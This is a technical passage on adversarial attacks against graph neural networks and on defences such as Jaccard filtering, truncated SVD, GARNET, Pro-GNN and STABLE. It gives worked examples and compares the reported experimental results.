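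Both language-model filters assume that the model is good at recognising related texts, and it may have an unfair advantage on well-known graphs. Cora and PubMed are old public datasets, and Ma and colleagues think language models were probably trained on them. They included Tape-arxiv23 because it appeared after many of the models they tested. Their filter gained 3.6 points on that dataset under Metattack and 7.6 under DICE, so prior exposure probably does not fully explain the filter's gains.

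A more serious assumption is that the attacker has not written or altered any of the texts. Ma and colleagues tested their filter only against attacks on edges, but in a separate experiment without the filter they combined Metattack with an attack that rewrites the papers' sentences. On PubMed, the rewriting lowered the accuracy of a GCN with vectors from E5-Large, a text-embedding model, from 84.7% to 77.1%. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) injects nodes with realistic text and links, without relying on the model's internals or a surrogate model. *S-GAP* (2026) attacks language models that work on graphs, either by injecting nodes or by rewriting an existing node's text and changing its edges at the same time. An attacker who controls both text and edges can write a text that fits the false neighbours, much as GANI does with word lists, and also controls part of the language model's input when it scores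 the edge.

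## Compressing the graph and its features: truncated SVD

Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) filters the whole adjacency matrix at once, keeping only its broadest patterns, whereas Jaccard filtering checks each edge separately by comparing the words of the two papers it connects. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) proposed truncated SVD as a defence in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, after noticing that Nettack's changes seemed to leave those patterns almost intact. The method needs no labels and can clean graphs without node features, such as Polblogs, where Jaccard filtering does not work.

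### Singular values and low-rank approximation

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For the adjacency matrix of a graph with $N$ nodes,

$$A=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the vectors $v_i$. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of its term, and the rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. For an undirected graph, the singular values equal the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $A$.

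For example, suppose eight papers form two groups of four, and each paper has a link to itself and to every other paper in its group. The adjacency matrix then consists of two blocks of ones, and two terms reproduce it exactly. One term describes the first group. It has $\sigma=4$ and vectors with entries of 1/2 for papers in that group and 0 for the rest, so every entry in the first block is $4\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=1$. The other term does the same for the second group. The remaining six singular values are zero, so the matrix has rank 2.

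Rank-$r$ truncation keeps the $r$ largest terms and drops the rest:

$$A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ than $A_r$, meaning that $\lVert A-A_r\rVert_F\le\lVert A-B\rVert_F$ for every $B$ of rank $r$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But the defender has only the attacked matrix $A'$, so truncating its SVD gives the best rank-$r$ approximation to the attacked graph. Whether this approximation is also close to the clean graph depends on how the attacker's changes are distributed among the terms of the SVD.

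### Filtering the graph and the words

Entezari and colleagues compute the SVD of both the attacked adjacency matrix and the attacked feature matrix, keep the top $r$ terms of each, and retrain the GCN on the two truncated matrices. An earlier defence for image classifiers similarly compresses pictures as JPEG files, which removes many changes too fine for the eye to notice.

In a matrix of papers and words, the leading SVD terms tend to describe words that occur together. Keeping only these terms gives a paper some weight on words that it doesn't contain but similar papers do, and should reduce the weight of a stray word that the attacker has added. Polblogs has no node features, and the identity matrix that usually replaces them has singular values that are all 1, so no ten terms are more important to keep than any others.

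A plot of the adjacency matrix's singular values before and after Nettack attacked one node first suggested the method. The large values were nearly unchanged, while the small ones differed. Entezari and colleagues therefore describe Nettack as a "high-rank" attack, meaning that it affects the terms with small singular values. However, the plot's logarithmic scale makes a small change to a small value look large. Adding one false edge between the two groups of four changes the leading singular values from 4 and 4 to 4.30 and 3.79, and raises two others from 0 to 0.79 and 0.70. All four changes are of roughly the same order, but on a logarithmic plot the small values would seem to change far more.

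### Why a small attack was expected to vanish

Entezari and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They let Nettack make $d+2$ changes to a target node of degree $d$. If all of these change edges at the target, the difference between the attacked and clean matrices, $\delta A=A'-A$, has nonzero entries only in the target's row and column. The row contains $d+2$ entries of 1 or −1, so its length, and the leading singular value of $\delta A$, is

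$$\sigma_1(\delta A)=\sqrt{d+2}.$$

Rank-$r$ truncation drops every component of the attacked matrix whose singular value is smaller than $\sigma_r$. Entezari and colleagues infer that truncation eliminates the attack when $\sqrt{d+2}<\sigma_r$, or $d<\sigma_r^2-2$, where $d$ is the target's number of neighbours. The attack could then survive only on targets with many neighbours, because they allow the attacker more changes.

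To find out how many nodes this would leave exposed, they fitted a power law to each graph's degrees and estimated the share of nodes with degree at least $\sigma_{10}^2$. The share was 0.13% on Citeseer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on Polblogs. If the argument is right, truncating to rank 10 should remove nearly every attack. A smaller $r$ would make the condition easier to meet, since $\sigma_r$ grows as $r$ shrinks, but would also discard more of the true graph.

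The weak step is inferring "eliminated" from "smaller than $\sigma_r$". The defender can decompose only the sum $A + \delta A$, and the SVD terms of that sum are generally not those of $A$ or $\delta A$.

### One false edge between two groups

In the example with eight papers, suppose the attacker adds one edge between a paper in the first group and a paper in the second. The leading singular value of this change is 1, far below the attacked graph's second singular value of 3.79, so by the criterion, truncating to rank 2 should remove it.

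| Pairs of papers | Clean | Attacked | Truncated to rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false edge | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Either end of the false edge with the other three papers across (6 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The other pairs across the groups (9 pairs) | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Pairs within a group | 1 | 1 | 0.98 to 1.10 |

Truncation cuts the weight of the false edge by about half but creates six weaker false edges. The attacked paper's total weight on the other group was 1 before filtering and is $0.45+3\times0.18=0.99$ after it. If the four papers in the other group have similar words, averaging over neighbours brings the attacked paper nearly as much misleading content as before.

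Larger groups do not fix this. With two groups of 100, the weight of the false edge falls to about 0.02, but the attacked paper also gains an edge of weight about 0.01 to each of the other 99 papers in the other group, so its total weight to that group is still about 1.

### Size and direction

The reason is that truncation depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Vu, Chunikhina and Raich (2020), in *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition*, derived what truncation does to a small change. For a clean matrix of rank exactly $r$, and a change whose leading singular value is below $\sigma_r/2$,

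$$(A+\delta A)_r\approx A+\delta A-P_U\,\delta A\,P_V.$$

$P_U$ keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to the clean matrix's leading vectors $u_1,\dots,u_r$, and $P_V$ does the same for $v_1,\dots,v_r$. Truncation therefore removes only the part of the change at right angles to the leading vectors on both sides. For the false edge between the groups of four, the formula gives weights of 7/16, 3/16 and −1/16 (0.44, 0.19 and −0.06), close to the exact values in the table.

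The formula also explains why the total weight does not fall. A GCN multiplies the adjacency matrix by columns of features. If a word is equally common throughout each group, its column is a combination of the leading vectors, so $P_V$ maps it to zero and the subtracted term has no effect on it. To a first approximation, truncation therefore leaves the false edge's influence unchanged for such words, which are also the ones that best distinguish the groups.

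Stable singular values are weak evidence that a graph's leading patterns have survived. Under Weyl's inequality, which Vu and colleagues cite, a change to the graph's matrix can shift each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the change. If that largest value is 1, a singular value of 30 stays between 29 and 31, whether or not the change is harmful. The singular vectors, which describe the patterns, can be much more sensitive, especially when several singular values are close together.

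Truncation removes false edges when they join nodes with only small entries in the leading singular vectors. Such nodes are probably common, because real citation graphs have thousands of nodes and ten components can describe only the largest or densest clusters. But truncation also removes most of these nodes' true edges. The GCN can then classify each of these nodes from its own words, which may explain some of the method's success in experiments.

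### The 2020 experiments

Entezari and colleagues tested the method on the largest connected components of three graphs. They labelled 20% of the nodes and split these equally between training and validation. On each of five random splits, they directly attacked 40 nodes, chosen in the usual mix, using Nettack, which could change both edges and features. Of the ranks they tried (5, 10, 15 and 50), rank 10 worked best on all three graphs. The table gives the fraction of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly.

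| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, Nettack | Rank 10, clean | Rank 10, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Cora-ML | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Polblogs | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

(Elsewhere in the paper the undefended figure for Polblogs under Nettack is 0.06.)

These are large gains, and truncation lowers accuracy on the clean graph by 3 to 6 points. With truncation, accuracy under Nettack was still lower than on the clean graph, by 16 points on Citeseer, 17 on Cora-ML and 22 on Polblogs. The two should have been close if truncation had removed nearly every attack. Feature changes may explain part of the gap on Citeseer and Cora-ML, since the $\sqrt{d+2}$ argument covers only edges, but not on Polblogs, which has no features.

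In *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) later tested even smaller attacks, letting Nettack flip just one edge per target, which gives $\delta A$ a leading singular value of 1. Every target had been classified correctly on the clean graph. SVD filtering raised the GCN's accuracy on the attacked targets from 35.0% to 70.0% on Cora, from 42.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer and from 45.0% to 60.0% on PubMed. The filter itself may have caused some of the remaining errors, but four in ten PubMed targets were still misclassified after an attack that is negligible under the criterion.

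Entezari and colleagues also tried t-PINE, a method that has low rank by design. It stacks the adjacency matrix on a second matrix that links each node to the nodes with the most similar features, and compresses the two together into a short vector for each node. With 32 numbers per node, t-PINE's accuracy on the Citeseer targets was 0.74 on the clean graph and 0.72 after Nettack. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cora-ML and from 0.87 to 0.30 on Polblogs. Entezari and colleagues suggest that the larger drop on Polblogs occurred because its targets had more neighbours, so Nettack was allowed more changes.

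### LowBlow

If truncation removes changes in the weak components, an attacker could put the changes in the strong ones. Entezari and colleagues tested this against their own defence with an attack called LowBlow. It starts with Nettack's changes, computes the SVD of $\delta A$, and replaces some of its leading singular values and vectors with the corresponding ones from the clean adjacency matrix. The attacker rebuilds $\delta A$ from the altered terms, adds it to the clean matrix, and does the same with the features. Because the clean vectors extend across much of the graph, the changes no longer concentrate on the target and its new neighbours. LowBlow produces a matrix of fractional changes instead of a list of $d+2$ edges, so the size of its perturbation is hard to compare with Nettack's.

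LowBlow lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy on Citeseer's target nodes to 0.05. Truncation to rank 10 raised it only to 0.31, compared with 0.64 under Nettack. With truncation, accuracy under LowBlow was 0.35 on Cora-ML and 0.38 on Polblogs.

Entezari and colleagues argued that their own attack, LowBlow, is easy to notice. It changed the degrees of the best-connected nodes, and the new degree distribution failed a statistical test for similarity to the original. When they allowed only edges that preserved the distribution, the changes again affected the small singular values, as with Nettack. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank and that truncation therefore defends against them.

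This conclusion is too general to draw from one modified attack, for which the paper reports singular values but no accuracy. It also fails in the graph of eight papers. Suppose $a$ and $b$ belong to one group, and $c$ and $d$ to the other. The attacker deletes the links $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ and adds $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$. Every paper still has the same number of neighbours, so no test based on degrees can detect the attack. Each of the four papers now has a weight of 1 on the wrong group, which truncation to rank 2 reduces only to 0.83. The leading singular value of the change is 2, below the attacked graph's second singular value of 3.24, so the criterion would again have predicted that truncation would remove the attack. An attack can preserve degrees and still align with the leading singular vectors, and adaptive attacks on SVD filtering can search for such changes directly.

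Truncation can make a classifier less accurate than it would be with no defence. In *GARNET*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) built a version of LowBlow from Metattack and used it on Cora with a budget of 20% of the edges. Their classifier was GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give information from different distances. Its accuracy was 74.8% without a defence and 26.0% with SVD filtering. The attack harmed the undefended model little more than ordinary Metattack did, but the filter kept the components that contained the attack and removed much of the true structure that had offset them.

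### Which low-frequency components are stable

To examine the claim that strong components resist attack, Chang and colleagues studied the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$, whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Components with positive eigenvalues are "low-frequency" because they tend to vary smoothly along the edges, while those with negative eigenvalues tend to change sign between neighbours. A GCN's averaging favours the smooth components, so it is roughly a low-pass filter.

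Suppose a component has eigenvalue $\lambda$ and takes the values $a$ and $b$ at two nodes. Chang and colleagues give the change in the eigenvalue after adding an edge between the nodes as

$$\Delta\lambda=2ab-\lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

For a low-frequency component with $\lambda$ near 1, this is about $-(a-b)^2$. An edge between two nodes that both have values of 0.1 hardly changes the eigenvalue. If the component belongs mainly to one community and the nodes have values of 0.2 and 0, the change is −0.04. Low-frequency components are therefore stable when the new edge joins similar nodes, but vulnerable when it joins nodes from different communities, as attackers' edges usually do. For a high-frequency component with $\lambda$ near −1, the change is about $(a+b)^2$, so which component is less stable depends on the nodes the attacker picks.

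Chang and colleagues derived a "robust interval" of eigenvalues within which a low-frequency component changes less than the high-frequency ones. They checked the lowest quarter of the frequencies on five graphs after one-edge attacks on 40 target nodes, and on average only about 40% of these frequencies fell inside the interval.

The exact interval needs caution because its derivation assumes that all $N$ eigenvectors are non-negative and orthogonal to one another. Two such vectors can't both be positive at the same node, so each of the $N$ vectors must be positive at exactly one of the $N$ nodes. No graph with edges between different nodes has eigenvectors like that. The underlying point doesn't depend on this assumption. A standard formula that Vu and colleagues quote gives the first term, $2ab$, without it, and the second term comes from the new edge raising the degrees of its two endpoints.

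Chang and colleagues built a learned method, GCN-LFR, in which an ordinary GCN shares its weights with an auxiliary network that uses only low-frequency components and learns how much to rely on each one. Under the one-edge attack, GCN-LFR reached 80.0% accuracy on Cora, ten points more than SVD filtering, but did five points worse than SVD filtering on Citeseer. Against Metattack, SVD filtering helped little in their experiments, raising the GCN's accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.6 points on the five graphs. On Cora it raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7%, while GCN-LFR reached 77.7%.

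### What truncation assumes about the attacker

SVD filtering assumes that the attacker makes few changes and that these changes form no pattern. Local attacks fit this assumption fairly well because they alter only a few edges around one node. Global attacks fit it less well because many false edges between the same two classes can form a strong component of their own. At the extreme, an attacker who linked every pair across the two groups of four would produce a matrix filled with ones, which has rank 1, so truncation would keep every false edge.

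Truncation also depends on the attacker being unaware of the filter, or at least not choosing edges that align with the leading vectors. It can counter deleted edges as well as added ones. If the attacker deletes one edge inside a group of four, truncation to rank 2 restores it with a weight of 0.67, because the rest of the group's pattern implies that it should be there. Truncation can also counter changes to the features, although changes that follow common combinations of words would presumably get past it.

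The method assumes that a few strong components contain most of what the classifier needs. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025) describes the low rank of real graphs as a widely accepted assumption, but it holds only approximately. The clean Cora graph has a rank far above 50, a typical choice for the filter, and Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on the clean graph rose markedly as they kept more components. In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) likewise found that clean accuracy on Cora fell further at lower ranks, and that the filter did not remove changes aligned with a dominant pattern in the model's outputs.

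### Memory, and a sparse alternative

Most pairs of nodes in a real graph have no edge between them, so a computer can store just the edges. After truncation, almost every pair has a small positive or negative weight, as in the table for the eight papers. The ogbn-arxiv graph has 169,343 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has about 28.7 billion entries. Storing all of them as 32-bit numbers takes about 115 gigabytes, before any training. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, SVD filtering ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv and, with GPRGNN, even on the much smaller PubMed.

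In principle, the defender can avoid building the full matrix by multiplying the features by $V_r^\top$, then $\Sigma_r$, then $U_r$, which gives the same product. At rank 50, the two sets of singular vectors for ogbn-arxiv take up only about 68 megabytes. This would save memory, but it would not recover the structure that truncation discards or remove the negative weights, which Deng and colleagues blame for some of the method's poor results on heterophilous graphs.

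GARNET uses the leading components to build a new, sparse graph. It computes the smallest $r$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalised Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, together with their eigenvectors $q_i$. Typically $r$ is about 50. The matrix

$$Q=\left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,q_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,q_r\right]$$

has one row for each node, which serves as the node's position in an $r$-dimensional space. If the leading eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix are non-negative, $QQ^\top$ is exactly its rank-$r$ truncation. GARNET thus starts with the same information as an SVD filter but never writes out the dense matrix.

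Next, GARNET links each node to its $k$ nearest neighbours in this space (for example, 50), using a fast approximate search. Deng and colleagues justify this by proving that the squared distances along a graph's edges add up to at most $0.25r$, however large the graph is, so true edges should mostly join nearby nodes. The new graph still has too many edges, so GARNET computes a second set of positions from it. For each edge, it divides the squared distance between the endpoints in the second set by the squared distance in the first, and deletes the edge if the ratio is low. An edge with a high ratio joins nodes that were close in the original space but would be far apart in the new graph without a direct link. This test approximates a maximum-likelihood estimate of the graph that produced the positions in $Q$. An ordinary GNN then trains on the remaining edges.

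The table compares accuracy on the clean graph with accuracy under Metattack, which had a budget of 20% of the edges on Cora and PubMed. The classifier is a GCN on those two graphs and GPRGNN on Chameleon and Squirrel.

| Graph | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | SVD, clean | SVD, attacked | GARNET, clean | GARNET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.4% | 56.3% | 73.9% | 62.4% | 79.6% | 73.9% |
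| PubMed | 87.2% | 77.2% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Chameleon | 61.4% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 45.1% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Squirrel | 39.5% | 35.2% | 31.4% | 23.9% | 43.4% | 42.0% |

SVD filtering does well on PubMed, where the attack barely affects it. This may be because PubMed's words are informative enough that the classifier needs little detail from the graph. On Chameleon and Squirrel, SVD filtering is worse than no defence, even under attack. GARNET loses nearly six points of accuracy to the attack on Cora, but little on the other three graphs.

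GARNET also runs on much larger graphs. Deng and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv using GR-BCD, a greedy variant of PR-BCD that needs less memory, with a budget of 50% of the edges. The attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended GCN from 70.7% to 39.1%, and that of the same model with GARNET from 69.9% to 60.9%. The whole process took 40 minutes.

GARNET clearly improves on plain truncation, but it still relies on the attack leaving the leading components almost unchanged. Deng and colleagues chose LowBlow as their adaptive test because the nearest-neighbour step has no gradient for an attacker to follow. GARNET reached 77.7% on Cora under LowBlow, compared with 26.0% for SVD filtering. The missing gradient makes an attack harder to compute but not impossible, since an attacker can replace the nearest-neighbour step with a smooth approximation.

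### Low rank inside a learned model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, apply the low-rank idea to learned node features. They note that most low-rank graph defences have instead reduced the rank of the adjacency matrix. Their method trains an autoencoder on the attacked graph to give each node a vector of learned features. The training loss penalises the sum of all but the largest eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ contains these vectors, and cross-validation determines how many of the largest eigenvalues are left out of this sum. A generative model then uses the learned features to create labelled artificial nodes and edges, and the classifier trains on the attacked graph with these additions.

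The penalty encourages low rank but lets training accept a higher rank for more accurate reconstruction, whereas truncation sets a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues found that, in the graphs they examined, the leading directions of the learned features contained more information about labels than about the attack. But RGDM leaves every false edge in the graph that the classifier receives. On Citeseer, adding 785 artificial edges lowered the share of false edges from 25% to about 20.6% on the paper's measure, only because the total number of edges grew. Wang and colleagues also prove an error bound, but it applies to a linear classifier on fixed learned features, not to the GNN that makes the final predictions.

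## Learning a cleaner graph together with the classifier

Jaccard filtering and truncated SVD change the graph once, before training starts, so the labels cannot influence which edges are kept. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* calls this separation from training a drawback of preprocessing. The alternative it presents is graph structure learning, which trains the edges along with the classifier. Wu and colleagues had tried a simple version on one attacked node before they settled on their fixed rule. In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with Pro-GNN, short for "property GNN", which adds penalties that favor the properties clean graphs usually have.

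### The five terms of Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN replaces the attacked adjacency matrix $A'$ with a learned symmetric matrix $S$, whose entries are edge weights between 0 and 1. It searches for the $S$ and the GCN parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lVert A'-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S,X).$$

The defender sets $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, which control the strength of each term relative to the first.

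The term $\lVert A'-S\rVert_F^2$ keeps the learned graph close to the observed one, since an attacker with a small budget leaves most edges unchanged. It squares the differences, so lowering an entry from 1 to 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the term, while lowering it to 0 adds 1.

The sparsity term $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. It favours a graph in which most pairs of nodes have no edge.

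The low-rank term $\lVert S\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Rank is awkward to minimise because it changes in whole steps, whereas the nuclear norm changes gradually with the edge weights. In the graph of eight papers from the previous section, the clean matrix has singular values 4 and 4, so its nuclear norm is 8. Adding one false edge between the groups raises it to $4.30+3.79+0.79+0.70=9.58$. Deleting one true edge inside a group also raises it, to 9.12, so this penalty can favour restoring a deleted edge as well as removing an added one. Jin and colleagues similarly found in real data that Metattack increased the rank of the adjacency matrix, and that removing the false edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than removing true ones.

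The smoothness term penalises edges between nodes with different features:

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of the learned graph and $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ in it. Ignoring the scaling by degree, the squared distance between two papers with binary word features is the number of words that occur in only one of them. In the earlier Jaccard example, the target paper differs from its true neighbour in 2 words and from the two false neighbours in 7 and 6. A filter with a threshold of 0 kept the edge to the second false neighbour because the papers share one word, but here the penalty on that edge is three times the penalty on the true edge. However, counting differences makes long papers look less alike. Two related papers with 20 words each, 12 of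 them shared, differ in 16 words, while two unrelated papers with 4 words each differ in only 8.

The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$, is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled nodes, computed on the learned graph.

### How labels can override the penalties

Suppose the attacked graph contains an edge, and each unit of its weight $s$ adds a total of $c$ to the objective through the sparsity, smoothness and classification terms. If we ignore the low-rank term, the best weight minimises $(1-s)^2+cs$, so it is $1-c/2$, or 0 if $c$ exceeds 2.

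If two papers have so little in common that the penalties alone bring $c$ to 2, the edge between them disappears. But if the edge helps classify a labelled paper and so lowers the loss by 1.5 per unit of weight, $c$ falls to 0.5 and the edge keeps a weight of 0.75. Pro-GNN thus applies the assumptions behind Jaccard filtering and truncated SVD as penalties, so an edge between dissimilar papers, or one that fits no broad pattern, can remain if it helps enough in classifying the labelled papers.

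This protection covers only part of the graph. A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on edges within two steps of that node, and Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, so the classification term has little or no effect on many edges. That term can also favor a false edge that happens to help the model fit its training nodes.

### The alternating updates

Training starts with $S=A'$ and random GCN parameters, then alternates between improving the graph and improving the classifier. To update the graph, Pro-GNN takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the closeness, smoothness and classification terms. The other two terms have no gradient at some points, so it handles them by soft-thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from each number and replaces any negative result with zero. (For a negative entry, the rule shrinks the absolute value and keeps the sign.)

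Pro-GNN applies this rule to the singular values of $S$, with threshold $\eta\beta$, and rebuilds the matrix from the results. It then applies the rule to the entries of the rebuilt matrix, with threshold $\eta\alpha$. For example:

| Numbers | Before | Threshold | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three singular values | 5, 2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Three edge weights | 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |

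Truncation to rank 2 would have left the singular values at 5, 2 and 0. Soft-thresholding shrinks the strong components too, but it doesn't require choosing the rank in advance. Pro-GNN finishes the graph update by averaging $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric and clipping every entry to the range from 0 to 1. It then holds the new graph fixed and trains the GCN for a few steps before updating the graph again.

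Thresholding both the singular values and the entries works better than thresholding either alone. Truncating the attacked graph of eight papers spread the false edge over several weaker ones, leaving the total weight on the wrong group almost unchanged. Suppose the defender instead subtracts 0.8 from each singular value. The false edge then has a weight of 0.37, the six new edges at its ends have 0.16 each, and the true edges have about 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry removes the six new edges and leaves 0.17 on the false edge and about 0.6 on the true ones. The attacked paper's links to its own group now outweigh its false link by about ten to one, up from three to one. Pro-GNN applies much smaller thresholds many times, while the closeness term pulls the weights back towards the attacked graph, so its results will be less tidy.

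On PubMed and Polblogs, Jin and colleagues found that false edges ended up with much lower weights than true ones after Metattack.

### What each term contributes

To test whether joint training matters, Jin and colleagues also built a version that learns the graph first and then trains the classifier. Another version trains both together but drops the smoothness term. The table gives accuracy on Cora after Metattack changed the stated share of edges.

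| Version | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 76.6% | 65.1% | 47.5% |
| Graph first, then classifier | 73.7% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Joint, without smoothness | 82.8% | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Joint, all terms | 82.3% | 76.4% | 69.7% |

At a 5% perturbation rate, joint training improves accuracy by almost nine points over learning the graph separately, which does worse than no defence. Presumably the penalties do more harm than the attack when most of the graph is still intact. At 25%, the two-stage version is slightly ahead. The smoothness penalty makes almost no difference at 5% but adds 13 points at 25%. On Citeseer it adds only 2.6 points at 25%, and on PubMed less than 0.1.

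The low-rank term seems to matter most. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, a well-chosen weight $\beta$ on this term raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with $\beta=0$. Pro-GNN reached 79.0% in that setting and the undefended GCN 70.4%, so without the low-rank term Pro-GNN would have had little or no advantage over the GCN.

Jin and colleagues also tested each of the four weighted terms on its own. Low rank did best, and smoothness also did much better than the undefended GCN. Sparsity helped only under heavy attack. The classification loss worked well under light attacks and worse as the attacks grew, perhaps because the labels can correct a few edges but not rebuild a badly damaged graph. The method still does well when low rank is the only term, even though the labels then have no influence on the graph. The poor result of the two-stage version at 5% therefore probably has a cause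 other than the missing labels.

Pro-GNN needs more tuning than a filter with one threshold. If $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ is too large, the learned graph loses edges and can shrink to $S=0$. In *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran Pro-GNN with its default settings, whereas Jin and colleagues had tuned it on validation data. With 20% of edges changed, Li, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 64.4% on Cora and 55.5% on Citeseer, while Jin and colleagues had reported 73.3% and 70.0%. On Citeseer, Pro-GNN did slightly worse than the undefended GCN in the 2022 experiments, which reached 56.3%. The attacked graphs and data splits may also have differed, but gaps of 9 and 15 points suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings.

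Even with careful tuning, Pro-GNN may not justify its added complexity. In a recent comparison by Jia and colleagues, it was 2 to 26 points more accurate than an undefended GCN in every case under Metattack. But wherever Jaccard filtering was applicable, it beat Pro-GNN by 4 to 12 points.

### Running time and graph size

Jin and colleagues give no running times, but Deng and colleagues describe Pro-GNN as extremely slow because it computes a new SVD in every epoch (one round of training). *Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure and Embedding Learning* (2024) presents UPGNN, a related method that trains without labels, and reports that its SVD takes time of order $N^3$ in each iteration, where $N$ is the number of nodes. PubMed has about eight times as many nodes as the largest connected component of Cora, so at that rate each SVD would take about 500 times as long. A faster version of UPGNN works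 with a smaller low-rank core instead of decomposing the full matrix.

Memory sets a harder limit. Pro-GNN can give any pair of nodes a weight, so it must store the full $N\times N$ matrix, its gradient and its singular vectors. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) puts one such matrix at 1.56 gigabytes for PubMed and about 24 terabytes for ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes. PubMed was the largest graph that Jin and colleagues used. *EvenNet* (2022) omitted Pro-GNN from its ogbn-arxiv experiments because of its memory needs, and Deng and colleagues ran out of memory with it on ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products.

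### STABLE: representations first, graph second

Methods that judge edges by similarity commonly compare either raw node features or a classifier's representations, and Li and colleagues argue that both are unreliable. Raw features contain no information about the graph, so filters that use them delete many true edges. A classifier's representations include that information, but the attack has degraded the classifier. They illustrate this with GRCN, which sets edge weights from the classifier's representations. On the clean Cora graph, GRCN reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for Jaccard filtering. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, GRCN fell to 65.4%, while Jaccard filtering fell only to 73.1%.

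STABLE learns its representations without labels. It first deletes edges with a rough Jaccard filter, using a threshold of 0.03 on Cora. It then creates two "views" of the filtered graph, each with a random fifth of the deleted edges put back. A one-layer GCN computes a vector $h_i$ for each node of the filtered graph. Averaging the node vectors in view $j$ and applying a sigmoid gives a summary $s_j$ of that view.

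A second small network, the discriminator $D$, receives a node vector and a summary and estimates the probability that they belong together. For contrast, STABLE shuffles the features among the nodes and computes false node vectors $\tilde{h}_i$. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\ln D(h_i,s_j)+\ln\left(1-D(\tilde{h}_i,s_j)\right)\right],$$

where $M=2$ is the number of views. The loss is low when the discriminator accepts real node vectors and rejects shuffled ones. Since the real vectors must match the summaries of views that contain restored edges, Li and colleagues expect them to become insensitive to such edges.

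They describe the restored edges as a slight attack, which slightly overstates how harmful these edges are. On Cora with 20% of edges changed, the rough filter deleted 1,705 edges, 691 false and 1,014 genuine. They also count 259 of the genuine edges as harmful because these join papers with different labels, bringing the harmful share to 56%. Even so, restoring these edges worked better in their tests than adding and removing edges at random, and the difference grew as the attack got stronger.

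To refine the graph, STABLE goes back to the attacked graph and deletes every edge whose endpoints have a cosine similarity at or below a second threshold (0.2 on Cora). This step can therefore keep true edges that the rough filter deleted by mistake. STABLE then links each node to the $k$ nodes most similar to it, to dilute the effect of any false edges that remain. The best $k$ on Cora rose from 1 on the clean graph to 7 under a 20% attack and 13 under a 50% attack.

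### Why learned similarity can work better

Averaging over neighbours can reveal that two papers are related even when they share no words. Suppose one paper contains words 1 and 2, another contains words 3 and 4, and both link to the same two papers, which each contain all four words. The first two papers have a Jaccard score of 0, so the simplest filter would delete an edge between them. Adding each paper's word vector to those of the two shared neighbours gives $(3,3,2,2)$ and $(2,2,3,3)$, whose cosine similarity is $24/26 \approx 0.92$. Neighbours can also show that the endpoints of a false edge belong to different topics even though they share a word. Training can also reduce the influence of words that are common everywhere.

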